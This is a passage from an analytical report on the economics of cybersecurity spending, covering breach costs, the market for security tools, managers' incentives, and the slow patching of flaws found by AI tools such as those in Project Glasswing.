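With ten surfaces, the multiplier is 10 when γ is 0, about 3.6 when γ is 0.2, and 1 when γ is 1. Even modest information sharing therefore removes most of the disadvantage of having many surfaces.

A firm can connect its own records in this way, but only other firms have the records that would reveal a campaign against many organisations at once. Each member of a sharing group bears the cost of contributing and gets a small part of the benefit, so Bono expects members to share too little. Bono acknowledges arguing this part by analogy rather than deriving it from a model with several defenders. Varian's total-effort case independently supports the same conclusion.

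### When defence sends attackers elsewhere

In all these models a firm's security helps its neighbours or leaves them unaffected. If attackers choose among targets, it can harm them.

Suppose an attacker will strike one of two identical firms, and the victim will lose $1 million. Each firm can pay $100,000 for a visible defence that makes the attacker prefer the other firm but does not stop an attack. With no defences, each firm has an expected loss of $500,000. If one firm buys the defence, the other is certain to be attacked, so it buys too. The attacker then chooses at random again, and each firm's expected cost has risen to $600,000, so both have overinvested. If the defence also stopped more than a fifth of the attacks on a protected firm, the two firms would be better off with it than with no defences.

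*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) analyzes firms' security investments in networks of any shape. Each firm chooses its probability of being immune to an infection that spreads along the network's links. When attacks are random, a firm's immunity also protects the firms that the infection would have reached through it, and firms invest too little as long as security is expensive enough to keep their investments small. The shortfall is largest at "gatekeepers", the firms an infection must pass through to reach others. A contractor that runs the computers of many small clinics might be one. The best investment for the group depends on how many others a firm shields, but the firm bases its own choice on how well gatekeepers shield it.

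In a version of the model where the attacker observes every firm's security and starts the infection where it will spread furthest, one firm's investment makes the others likelier targets, which leads them to invest more in turn. This pushes firms towards overinvestment, and in some networks, but not all, the effect outweighs the benefit of stopping the infection.

Even the usual claim that firms underinvest in security depends on certain assumptions. To show underinvestment, *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013), an earlier version of the article, assumes that the cost of security rises steeply enough with its level and that the network is either symmetric or locally shaped like a tree.

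Bono applies the same logic to AI. An attacker picks the firm for which the prize multiplied by the chance of success is highest, so each firm has a reason to spend until it is no longer the best target. Together with the argument about shared warnings, this predicts that firms will invest too much in private defence and too little in shared detection. The prediction of overinvestment is the stronger of the two because it follows from how the attacker chooses targets, but Bono did not derive the combined result for many competing defenders either.

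How a firm's defensive AI affects other firms depends largely on whether attackers can see it. Kunreuther and Heal mention LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so each device made stealing any car riskier, and owners bought too few. An AI tool that reads sign-in records inside a firm is similarly hard to see from outside, so it should deter attackers in general more than it diverts them to other firms. A fully patched public website is easier to check and more likely to divert them.

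Diversion also requires attackers to have limited time. If an attempt costs very little, as the AISI test suggests it soon may, a criminal who fails at one firm can try again there and still attack the next, so both firms would be attacked anyway. Cheap automated attacks should therefore weaken the argument that firms overinvest and make the model of random attacks more realistic. The argument remains stronger for attacks that need scarce human work, such as a long negotiation over a large ransom.

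Attackers can also switch methods within the same firm. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a method the firm can detect and one it cannot. Suppose the two methods start out equally rewarding, and the reward from each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If better detection halves the reward from the detectable method, the attacker raises the share of effort spent on the undetectable one from 50% to 80%. Total harm falls by about 21%, but harm through the undetectable method rises by about 26%. In their setting, the undetectable method leads to the irreversible failures that spread across the financial system, so a bank could reduce its own losses while increasing those that fall on others. This result depends on the attacker's total effort being fixed. If better detection made some attackers give up, harm through the undetectable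 method could fall as well.

### What breached firms pay

Theory gives reasons why firms might spend too little or too much on security, so the size of their losses matters. Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, found that a typical breach cost a company about $200,000 and that most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue (*Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses*, RAND, 2016). Romanosky said that a breach may be bad for the victim but "doesn't change the behavior or strategy of a company" (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2016).

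The same study put the typical firm's yearly security budget at roughly $200,000. That budget has presumably already made breaches rarer and cheaper, so the observed loss is smaller than the one the firm would face without it. Applying the 37% ceiling from the Gordon–Loeb model to the observed loss can therefore make firms seem to overspend, even counting only their own losses. If a firm were certain to have one typical breach every year, the ceiling would justify spending only about $74,000.

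The $200,000 is also a median, so half of the incidents cost more, some vastly more. eWeek's *Rand insurance payout study hints at smaller average data breaches* compares it with an annual total of $5.5 million from the Ponemon Institute and a figure of $150 million from Deloitte, which tried to include lost customers, higher insurance premiums and damage to the brand. The same ceiling applied to Ponemon's total would be about $2 million, ten times the typical budget, so the choice of estimate can reverse the conclusion about whether firms underspend.

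The Equifax breach shows how much rare, expensive breaches matter. Surnow's *Who Pays?* puts its short-term costs at $221.5 million, its legal settlements at $575–700 million and its court-ordered security improvements at $1 billion or more. The total of at least $1.8 billion is about 9,000 times Romanosky's figure for a typical breach. If one breach in 9,000 were that expensive, it would add about $200,000 to the average cost of a breach without changing the median. A firm that budgets for a typical breach could therefore underestimate its expected loss by half or more.

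Equifax paid far more than most breached firms, but it may not have paid for all the harm. The settlements come to between $4 and $5 for each of the roughly 148 million Americans whose records the attackers took. If the average person lost more than that, including time and worry, the public bore some of the harm. The $1 billion for improvements bought Equifax a safer system but did not compensate anyone for the breach.

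Share prices offer another measure, because they reflect what investors expect a breach to cost the company in the future. *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025), a survey of the research, cites a study by Kamiya and colleagues in which breaches of personal data reduced shareholder value by 1.09% within three days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $109 million. Evidence about longer periods is mixed. One study in the survey found no significant effect on performance over the following four quarters, while another found lower market values for up to 36 months. Other research found that breached firms faced higher interest rates and stricter loan terms.

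Customers often punish firms less than they say they will, but the evidence on this is also mixed. In one survey of more than 2,600 people, only 11% had stopped dealing with a company after a breach. But purchase records from an American department store showed that affected customers cut their spending by 30%. A breach can also help or hurt a firm's rivals. According to a study by Martin and colleagues, small breaches lowered competitors' share prices because investors feared similar attacks, while severe ones raised them because customers switched.

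These figures show that a typical firm has little reason to spend on security, but they don't measure the losses of patients, suppliers or the users of an infected program. The weak incentive fits the claim that firms underinvest, but it would fit equally well if most breaches did little harm to anyone. Among Italian firms, median spending on security was €4,530, about 15% of a typical worker's annual pay. To judge whether that is too little, we would need to know how much harm another €1,000 would have prevented, and to whom.

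Abrardi and colleagues also cite a survey of American executives by Gordon and others that found widespread underinvestment. Gordon and others attributed it to the difficulty of measuring returns and a habit of waiting to see what happens. These mistakes or delays hurt the firm itself and would persist even if it had to pay for every loss it caused.

The case that external losses cause underinvestment is strongest for firms whose failures spread widely, such as makers of common software, contractors with many clients and payment companies. Theory predicts underinvestment for most of these firms, and incidents such as the Exchange attack show that the losses to others can be enormous. For an ordinary firm that attackers pick from among many similar ones, it is uncertain whether spending is too low or too high, and no study described here has measured how many attacks its defences would divert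 to others.

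## How do managers judge a purchase whose success cannot be seen?

The Gordon–Loeb model assumes that a firm knows how much each dollar of security spending lowers its chance of a breach. In practice managers have to guess, because a prevented breach leaves no record and actual breaches are rare. Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current and former security chiefs in the United States for *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*. One asked, "how do you quantify something that doesn't happen?" and tracked progress on major projects instead. Such tracking shows whether staff have installed a tool, but not whether it was worth installing. Of the 310 security leaders in KPMG's *2026 Cybersecurity & Technology Risk Survey*, all at American organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, 42% said they struggled to show executives and boards what security spending had returned.

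### Telling luck from skill

Suppose an AI tool cuts a firm's yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. One firm buys it and an identical firm does not. After five years, the possible results are:

| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the firm without the tool has had a breach | 32% |
| Neither firm has had a breach | 46% |
| Both firms have had a breach | 9% |
| Only the firm with the tool has had a breach | 13% |

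An excellent purchase therefore looks excellent in only about a third of cases, and in 13% of cases a manager who bought nothing looks wiser than the one who made the purchase.

Managers learn little by waiting longer. If a manager initially thinks the tool is equally likely to halve the risk of a breach or to do nothing, ten years without a breach should raise their confidence that it works to only 63%. Reaching 95% would take 55 years without a breach, and a firm has only a 6% chance of going that long even if the tool works and cuts its annual risk to 5%.

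Pooling data from many firms is the only practical way to tell whether a security tool reduces breaches. Distinguishing a 10% annual breach rate from a 5% one takes about 435 firm-years with the tool and 435 without it, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). A single firm cannot produce that much data, but an insurer or a large supplier might have enough customers to make the comparison, and compulsory disclosure could supply similar data.

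Managers can also count only the breaches they notice. In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 650 security chiefs, 82% named a fall in incidents as their main evidence of a return on spending. But a firm that has ten incidents a year might notice only four. If a new tool prevents five of the ten and reveals the other five, the firm's count rises from four to five even though the real number has halved. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), a study of 993 Israeli firms, 46% of which reported an incident, warns that firms with weak security may not know about some of the attacks on them.

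Managers' own ratings of their defences may not help much either. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) describes a study, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of incidents varied widely.

### Lemons and silver bullets

A buyer who cannot measure results has to rely on what sellers claim. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this can ruin a market, and Anderson applied the argument to security products. In Anderson's example, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000, but at that price nobody sells a good car. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000 and only lemons are sold.

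The result can be worse for security tools, because a lemon may be worth nothing. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of losing $3 million. A tool that halves the risk is worth $150,000 a year to the firm. Suppose also that this tool costs $100,000 to supply, while a useless imitation costs $20,000. If half the tools on sale are useless and the firm cannot tell them apart, it will pay at most $75,000, so the supplier of the good tool leaves the market. The good tool stays on the market only if more than two-thirds of the tools on sale are good.

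A good supplier could try to stand out by offering a guarantee. A promise to pay the customer $2 million after any breach would cost the good supplier about $100,000 a year and the supplier of a useless tool $200,000. Independent testing is another remedy, but Anderson warned that its reliability depends on who pays for it. Under the Common Criteria, an official scheme for certifying security products, the supplier hires the testing laboratory and can look for a lenient one.

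Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objected that sellers don't know the quality of their products either. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but neither the owner nor the maker can easily check that it reduces burglaries. On this view, buyers copy one another's "best practices" because doing so protects them from blame. The objection matters for remedies such as guarantees, which reveal nothing about quality if the supplier is guessing too. Grigg's evidence is anecdotal, as the essay admits, but Anderson and Moore also doubted that software makers know the quality of their products.

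Buyers' complaints fit both theories. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) asked whether security had become a market for lemons. About 90% of the more than 100 people interviewed for the report said products did not have the effect sellers claimed, according to eSecurity Planet's *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results*. The security company Garrison Technology funded the author's time (techUK, 2020), and a seller might gain from a report that its rivals' products don't work.

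*Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (Moore, Dynes and Chang, 2015) found much more confidence among 40 executives, mostly security chiefs at large organisations. 85% said they had enough information to choose a product. Many of the larger firms tested the finalists on their own systems, and the executives most often named other firms' experience as their best source of information. This is evidence against a pure lemons market, at least for large buyers. But the executives may have been overconfident, since 46% thought their own organisation spent about the right amount on security and only 7% thought the same of their peers.

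Small firms are in a weaker position because they can rarely run such trials. In Sophos' *The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026* (2026), a survey by a security supplier, 43% of respondents said they lacked the skills or knowledge to assess suppliers, and this was more common in firms with fewer than 250 employees. If there is a lemons problem, small firms like the dental clinic are therefore more exposed to it than large ones like the bank.

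### Does AI make the products harder to judge?

AI makes this judgment harder in some ways. The National Academies found no widely accepted method for evaluating how well AI performs defensive tasks. A generative model's output can vary from one run to the next, and nobody can firmly guarantee its behaviour. A trial's results also apply only to the version tested, and a buyer who tests a tool in spring may be using a different model by autumn. KPMG reports that the most persistent barrier to fully integrating AI is a lack of trust that its results are accurate, reliable and explainable.

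Finding flaws is different because people can check the results. If a tool reports that a certain line of text makes a program display every patient's record, an engineer can type in the line and see whether it does. A software maker can also test a tool before buying it, by putting 20 flaws that its programmers had fixed back into a copy of its program and counting how many the tool finds. Suppose a good tool finds 80% of such flaws and a poor one 40%. If the maker accepts any tool that finds at least 13 of the 20, it will wrongly reject the good tool about 3% of the time and wrongly accept the poor one about 2% of the time. A few days' work could tell the good tool from the poor one, whereas comparing breach rates took hundreds of firm-years.

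The test measures flaws found, which is some distance from breaches prevented. If the old flaws are public, the model may have met them in training, so private ones make a fairer test. Most operators do not have the source code and would need someone else to do the testing. Still, for this job the lemons problem should shrink, because a supplier can prove its claims on the customer's own program or charge only for confirmed flaws. (Charging by the flaw would need a rule about severity, or the supplier would have a reason to report trivial ones.)

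Detection and response tools are harder to test this way. A firm can hire testers to attack its systems and count what the tool catches, but real attackers change their methods to evade it. Ruth and colleagues' participants used such tests but did not always trust them, and one said that a report with no findings usually meant the testers were bad.

### What the manager stands to lose

A manager who could measure a tool's value to the firm might still not act on it, because the manager's own risks differ from the firm's. For example, suppose that letting an AI tool disconnect machines without approval would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million breach from 10% to 5%, but add a 20% yearly chance of a false alarm that costs $200,000. On average, the firm would save $250,000 a year in avoided breaches and lose $40,000 to outages, so it should allow the automation.

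The manager who approves the automation might judge it differently from the firm, because managers generally compare outages and breaches by the blame they bring rather than by what they cost the firm. An outage is easy to trace to the manager's approval, whereas a breach can be blamed on criminals. If an outage led to dismissal half the time and a breach a fifth of the time, approving the automation would raise the manager's yearly chance of dismissal from 2% to about 11%. If a breach always led to dismissal and an outage did so only a tenth of the time, the manager, like the firm, would approve the automation.

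These numbers are invented, and the interviews with security chiefs show that fear of breaking things is strong but not how often either event ends a career. "We're not on mission if we're going to break something," one participant told Ruth and colleagues. Another needed senior leaders' support for an emergency update to the company's email program, because many employees might lose hours of work. But 78% of the chiefs in Splunk's survey worried about their own liability for security incidents. That worry could lead a chief to automate more, or just to keep better records showing that they followed the rules.

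Compliance requirements also help security teams get money. Some of Ruth and colleagues' participants began their budget requests with one because, as one participant put it, "you can't question it". Moore and colleagues found that compliance and a perceived reduction in risk were by far the most common reasons for investing. Three of the four executives who said that senior management did not support them also said that compliance was their main way to win more budget. A checklist item for having a detection tool rewards firms for buying one but may not ensure that anyone responds to its alerts. An old rule can also prevent a firm from using AI. One participant's company had to analyse its activity records by hand for a government contract that prohibited automated analysis.

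Breaches, including those at other companies, also make managers more willing to spend on security. In Moore and colleagues' study, 88% of participants said their security budget had grown, and most of those asked about management's support attributed it to recent breaches in the news, such as the one at the health insurer Anthem. The few firms whose managers gave too little support had suffered no recent security problems and saw no need to go beyond the legal minimum. A security chief who prevents every breach may therefore find it harder to justify next year's budget.

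Fear of AI may now have a similar effect. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations planned to spend more after a breach, but 85% planned to do so after learning what the most advanced AI could do in cyberattacks. All of these organisations had recently suffered a breach, so we cannot tell from the 85% figure how firms without one would react.

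In principle, the board should correct a manager who puts personal safety first. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study based on interviews with 20 directors and 18 security executives and consultants, suggests that most boards can't. Directors without security expertise asked questions such as "How are we doing?" and relied on the security chief to teach them how to oversee security, so the chief largely set the terms of the supervision. These directors were also less able to notice when a chief had left bad news out of a report. In a random sample of 1,000 listed American companies, fewer than 15% disclosed having a director with security expertise, while all of them had a financial expert. *Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022), based on interviews with 15 security chiefs and six senior leaders, compares the chief to a soothsayer. A board that cannot evaluate a chief's predictions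 is likely to judge the chief by results, which over a few years depend mostly on luck.

### Do firms buy the savings they can see?

If managers have trouble proving that they prevented losses, they are likely to prefer tools with benefits they can count. A team that receives 500 alerts a day and spends six minutes on each needs 50 hours of analysts' time a day. If AI correctly closes 60% of the alerts, it saves 30 of those hours, and the manager can show this within a week. A tool that only finds flaws before attackers do may be worth more, but the manager has no comparable figure to show for it. Firms are therefore likely to adopt AI first for sorting alerts and last for work that only prevents losses.

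IBM's 2026 figures fit this prediction. More than half of the organisations used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage vulnerabilities. Technical difficulty probably does not explain the gap, since Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes scanning for and managing vulnerabilities as the task best suited to agents.

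The pattern was missing a year earlier. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) divided security work into prevention, detection, investigation and response, and found that between 26% and 30% of organisations used AI and automation extensively in each. The two results can both be true, because the earlier question included older kinds of automation and "prevention" covers much more than managing vulnerabilities, including spam filtering. Still, anyone who had tested the prediction in 2025 would have rejected it.

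The 2026 gap has other possible causes. The security team usually handles detection, while fixing a flaw requires the cooperation of engineers who have other priorities. Detection tools also prevent losses as well as saving labour, so their popularity doesn't prove that managers buy them to save labour.

Managers' stated motives are evidence against this prediction. Only one of Moore and colleagues' participants ranked cost reduction among the top three reasons for investing in security. A modified version of the prediction may still hold, because many of those participants lacked staff rather than money. Some had approval to hire but could not find anyone. For them, the hours saved let the same team do more work. Two recent surveys support this reading. In Splunk's, 92% of the chiefs said that AI let their teams review more security events, and in KPMG's, 74% of the leaders expected their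 security staff to grow by more than 11%.

Finding flaws can save visible labour too. A security chief at a financial firm told Moore and colleagues that a nine-month programme of testing code had saved $1–2 million by catching mistakes early. The chief thought this was the first return-on-investment argument that would persuade the business side. Software makers save their own programmers' time when they catch mistakes early, so they should adopt flaw-finding AI sooner than operators do. This prediction is more specific than the original and would be easier to test.

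### IBM's breach-cost study

Managers who need a number for the budget meeting often use IBM's yearly study of breach costs, which the research firm Ponemon Institute carries out. The latest two editions report similar differences in cost between organisations that use AI and automation extensively in security and those that do not use them.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, all of which had suffered a breach | 600 | 602 |
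| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| How much less extensive users lost | $1.90 million | $1.93 million |
| How much sooner they identified and contained the breach | 80 days | 65 days |

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) calls the $1.93 million difference "cost savings", and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) recommends comparing it with the cost of tools and staff. Even if AI caused the whole difference, that comparison would overstate the saving, because a firm saves the money only if it is breached. For a firm with a 10% yearly chance of a breach, the saving is worth about $193,000 a year. Firm B can't save $1.93 million, because it would lose only $1 million in a breach. In IBM's 2025 edition, extensive users of AI lost 34% less than non-users.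 A 34% reduction in Firm B's expected loss of $100,000 a year would save it $34,000 a year.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole difference. For the 2025 edition, researchers held 3,470 interviews with people who knew about their organisation's breach, and asked them to estimate costs by marking a point on a line. The study covered breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records. IBM acknowledges that it did not choose the organisations scientifically, that the sample probably leans towards those with mature security programmes, and that factors it did not measure might explain the results. It also warns that margins of error cannot be applied to the data.

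The most likely problem is selection, meaning that firms that use AI heavily differ in other ways from those that don't. They may have more skilled staff, better records and newer systems, all of which make a breach cheaper. The 2025 edition of IBM's report separately links each of 21 tools and practices to lower breach costs. "Quantum security tools" are associated with a reduction of about $197,000, more than the $163,000 for generative AI security tools. But quantum security tools mainly protect against future computers that could break today's encryption, and those computers played no part in breaches in 2024. Most of that $197,000 presumably reflects the kind of firm that buys such tools, and the same could be true of much of the difference for AI.

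AI would most plausibly reduce costs by shortening breaches, but that does not seem to explain the whole saving. The *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) found that breaches lasting more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, and shorter ones $4.32 million. If AI turned every long breach into a short one, and duration alone caused the difference in cost, the saving would be $1.33 million, leaving the other $600,000 unexplained.

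Studying only breached firms also distorts the comparison. Suppose that non-users notice ten large breaches costing $6 million each, while AI users suffer the same ten and also notice ten small ones costing $1 million each. The users' average is $3.5 million, so AI appears to save $2.5 million per breach when it has saved nothing. IBM's minimum of 2,960 records reduces this effect but does not remove it. Selection can also hide a real benefit. If AI mainly stops small breaches, the users' average rises. Large companies probably use more AI and have more expensive breaches, which would also raise the users' average. The study therefore cannot show how much AI saves or whether it makes a breach less likely.

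Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows how simple comparisons can make more security appear to go with more harm. One reason is that firms often invest after a breach. The Israeli study corrected for this using firms' answers about a government security directive, which could lead some of them to take precautions for reasons unrelated to past attacks. After that correction, firms that adopted more precautions had fewer incidents. The basic precautions included prompt updates, backups and malware detection, so the result is encouraging for conventional security. The same method could also be used to study defensive AI.

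## Why do flaws found by AI stay unfixed?

Finding flaws is the defensive job whose results a buyer can check most easily, and AI has made it much faster. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries, whose code anyone may read and reuse, with little or no prompting. The same model helped find a flaw in the Firefox browser in 20 minutes, according to the Atlantic Council. Fixing flaws has sped up much less, and until a flaw is fixed, it is as useful to an attacker as it was before it was found.

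### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public for fear of misuse. Within weeks, these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results as of 22 May.

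| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Most of the 6,202 serious candidates never reached the maintainers, who look after open-source projects, often as unpaid volunteers. Reviewers had checked only 28% of the candidates. Of those, 91% were real, so far more candidates stalled for lack of reviewers than because they were false alarms. The 530 reports include 175 flaws that Anthropic sent unchecked at maintainers' request, so not all of them come from the rows above. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them.

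Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 flaws. Anthropic gave three explanations. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before the finder publishes the details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. And maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it probably understates the usual time.

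The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The table accounts for most of the low number of patches. The secrecy is harder to judge, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic instead publishes a code computed from each report. Outsiders will later be able to use the code to confirm that nobody has altered the report, but they can't use it to check whether an unpublished flaw is real.

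Later counts provide a better test of the explanations. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many flaws of all severities Anthropic had reported by May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the equivalent figures for November.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
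| Open-source projects involved | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic was right that more patches would come, but the 90 days had run out by late August for every flaw it had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch in November. (Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the true share could be somewhat lower.) Overload explains more of the backlog than the 90-day period does. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, and at the average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if no new reports arrived. Not all of them will need a patch, since 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without an independent check.

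Checking the flaws AI finds also remains slow. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reports a much lower count of 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to definitions. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The wider count was 421 in early September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and its rise to 629 shows that fixing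 had not stalled.

VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 of Anthropic's reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine were still awaiting a verdict, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). If each report took two hours to check, he would have spent 68 hours confirming six minor flaws. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are valid covers only the 17% that outside firms have reviewed, so it doesn't conflict with the curl results.

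Sending an unchecked report takes almost no effort, but dealing with it can take the recipient hours, which is an externality. Anthropic limits this by asking projects to opt in. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service of unreviewed reports only to projects that already keep up with verified ones. Cornelißen runs a smaller service that checks every finding and sends proof with it, and says that 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects now have a fix. Its average of eight findings per project is close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports per project can't explain the difference in fix rates. Fifteen projects are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that maintainers fix more flaws when the sender does the checking.

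### Who gains from a fix

Firms that scan their own code fix flaws much faster than maintainers who receive reports from outside. Claude Security is an Anthropic tool that scans a firm's programs and proposes repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the firms fixing their own code.

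A firm that pays engineers to repair its own program reduces its own losses, but a volunteer who repairs a library spends free time protecting thousands of companies that pay nothing. Unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October to give people a rest. It had already published 34 vulnerability records in September, its highest monthly total.

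The 2,100 repairs don't isolate the effect of incentives, because Anthropic did not say how many flaws the firms had found or how serious they were, and because firms don't have to coordinate with an outside finder. Firefox is a useful comparison because its code is open but Mozilla employs engineers to maintain it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser. Paid staff responsible for the product therefore seem to matter more than whether the code is public.

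### Why operators wait to install patches

Once a patch exists, operators still have to install it. The credit-rating agency Moody's reported in October 2026 that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data date from February, before Project Glasswing, and cover flaws visible from outside the networks of more than 9,000 organisations that Moody's rates, so they describe large borrowers better than small businesses (DIGIT, 2026, *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds*). Attackers are much quicker, with 71% of exploitation beginning within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation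 starts within a week of disclosure*).

Some flaws may never get fixed. The security company Detectify studied 1,293 firms and found that between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Firms that fix most flaws quickly could still have a similar share of old ones. If a firm learns of ten such flaws a week, fixes nine immediately and never fixes the tenth, then after two years it has 104 open flaws, and 88% of them are more than 90 days old.

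In *Patching and preventing issues*, an interview by Zorz (2026), Kunal Modasiya of Qualys, which sells tools for this work, gave several reasons for delay. One flaw may need several patches or a change of settings. If the affected program brings in revenue, stopping it to install a patch means losing sales. Patches have sometimes broken systems and left them down for longer than planned. The security team may also have to hand the repair to another team. Old systems are even harder to fix, because the maker may no longer issue patches and the people who understood the program may have left.

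Some delay is sensible because a patch can itself cause an outage. Suppose that installing a patch immediately has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs Firm A $500,000, and that two weeks of testing cuts this chance to 0.2%. Testing then saves $9,000 on average. A breach would cost Firm A $5 million, so it should test first if the chance of a breach through that flaw during those two weeks is below 0.18%. If it also counted the $5 million that a breach would cost others, the limit would be 0.09%. If AI did the same testing in two days, attackers would have only a seventh as long to exploit the flaw.

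For most flaws, the chance of a breach within two weeks probably is that low. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, found that attacks concentrate on a small share of known vulnerabilities. The chance is probably much higher for a flaw that criminals are already using, so firms should patch it far sooner. Yet the two medians in the Moody's report differ by only 20 days. Concern about outages can explain a few weeks of testing, but it is a poor explanation for waiting 87 days while attacks are under way.

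### Why a scanner is worth little on its own

A firm that can't keep up with the flaws it already knows about gains little from finding more. Suppose each repair reduces a software maker's expected loss by $2,000. The maker learns of 60 flaws a year, and its engineers have time to fix 100. An AI scanner would find 300 more flaws for $50,000 a year, and another engineer could fix 100 more for $150,000 a year.

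| Purchase | Flaws fixed per year | Cost | Reduction in expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Scanner | 100 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Engineer | 60 | $150,000 | $0 | −$150,000 |
| Both | 200 | $200,000 | $280,000 | $80,000 |

The engineer is worth paying for only if the maker also has the scanner. If the maker already knew of 150 flaws a year, the scanner alone would add no repairs, and the maker would lose the whole $50,000. The longer list of known flaws might even be used against the maker in court. In the Gordon–Loeb model, α, the protection each dollar buys, therefore depends on how much the firm already spends on repairs, so two firms could buy the same scanner and get very different values of α.

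The example assumes that every flaw is equally dangerous. Since attackers use so few flaws, a tool that picked out the ten they were most likely to use from a list of 1,000 could be worth more than one that added 1,000 to the list. Some firms seem to be moving in this direction. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting company Accenture says that about 80% of clients' attention initially went to patching faster, and that about 80% now goes to rethinking their approach. These figures are his impression, and Accenture sells advice on the subject.

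Ranking flaws by severity alone could be a mistake, because AI can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. Rocky Giglio of Cloud Security Pros told Alspach that a firm that fixes only the flaws with the highest scores may leave attackers what they need. To rank flaws usefully, a firm has to consider what an attacker could reach through each one, and that requires an up-to-date list of machines, which many firms lack.

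### Automatic patching and the CrowdStrike outage

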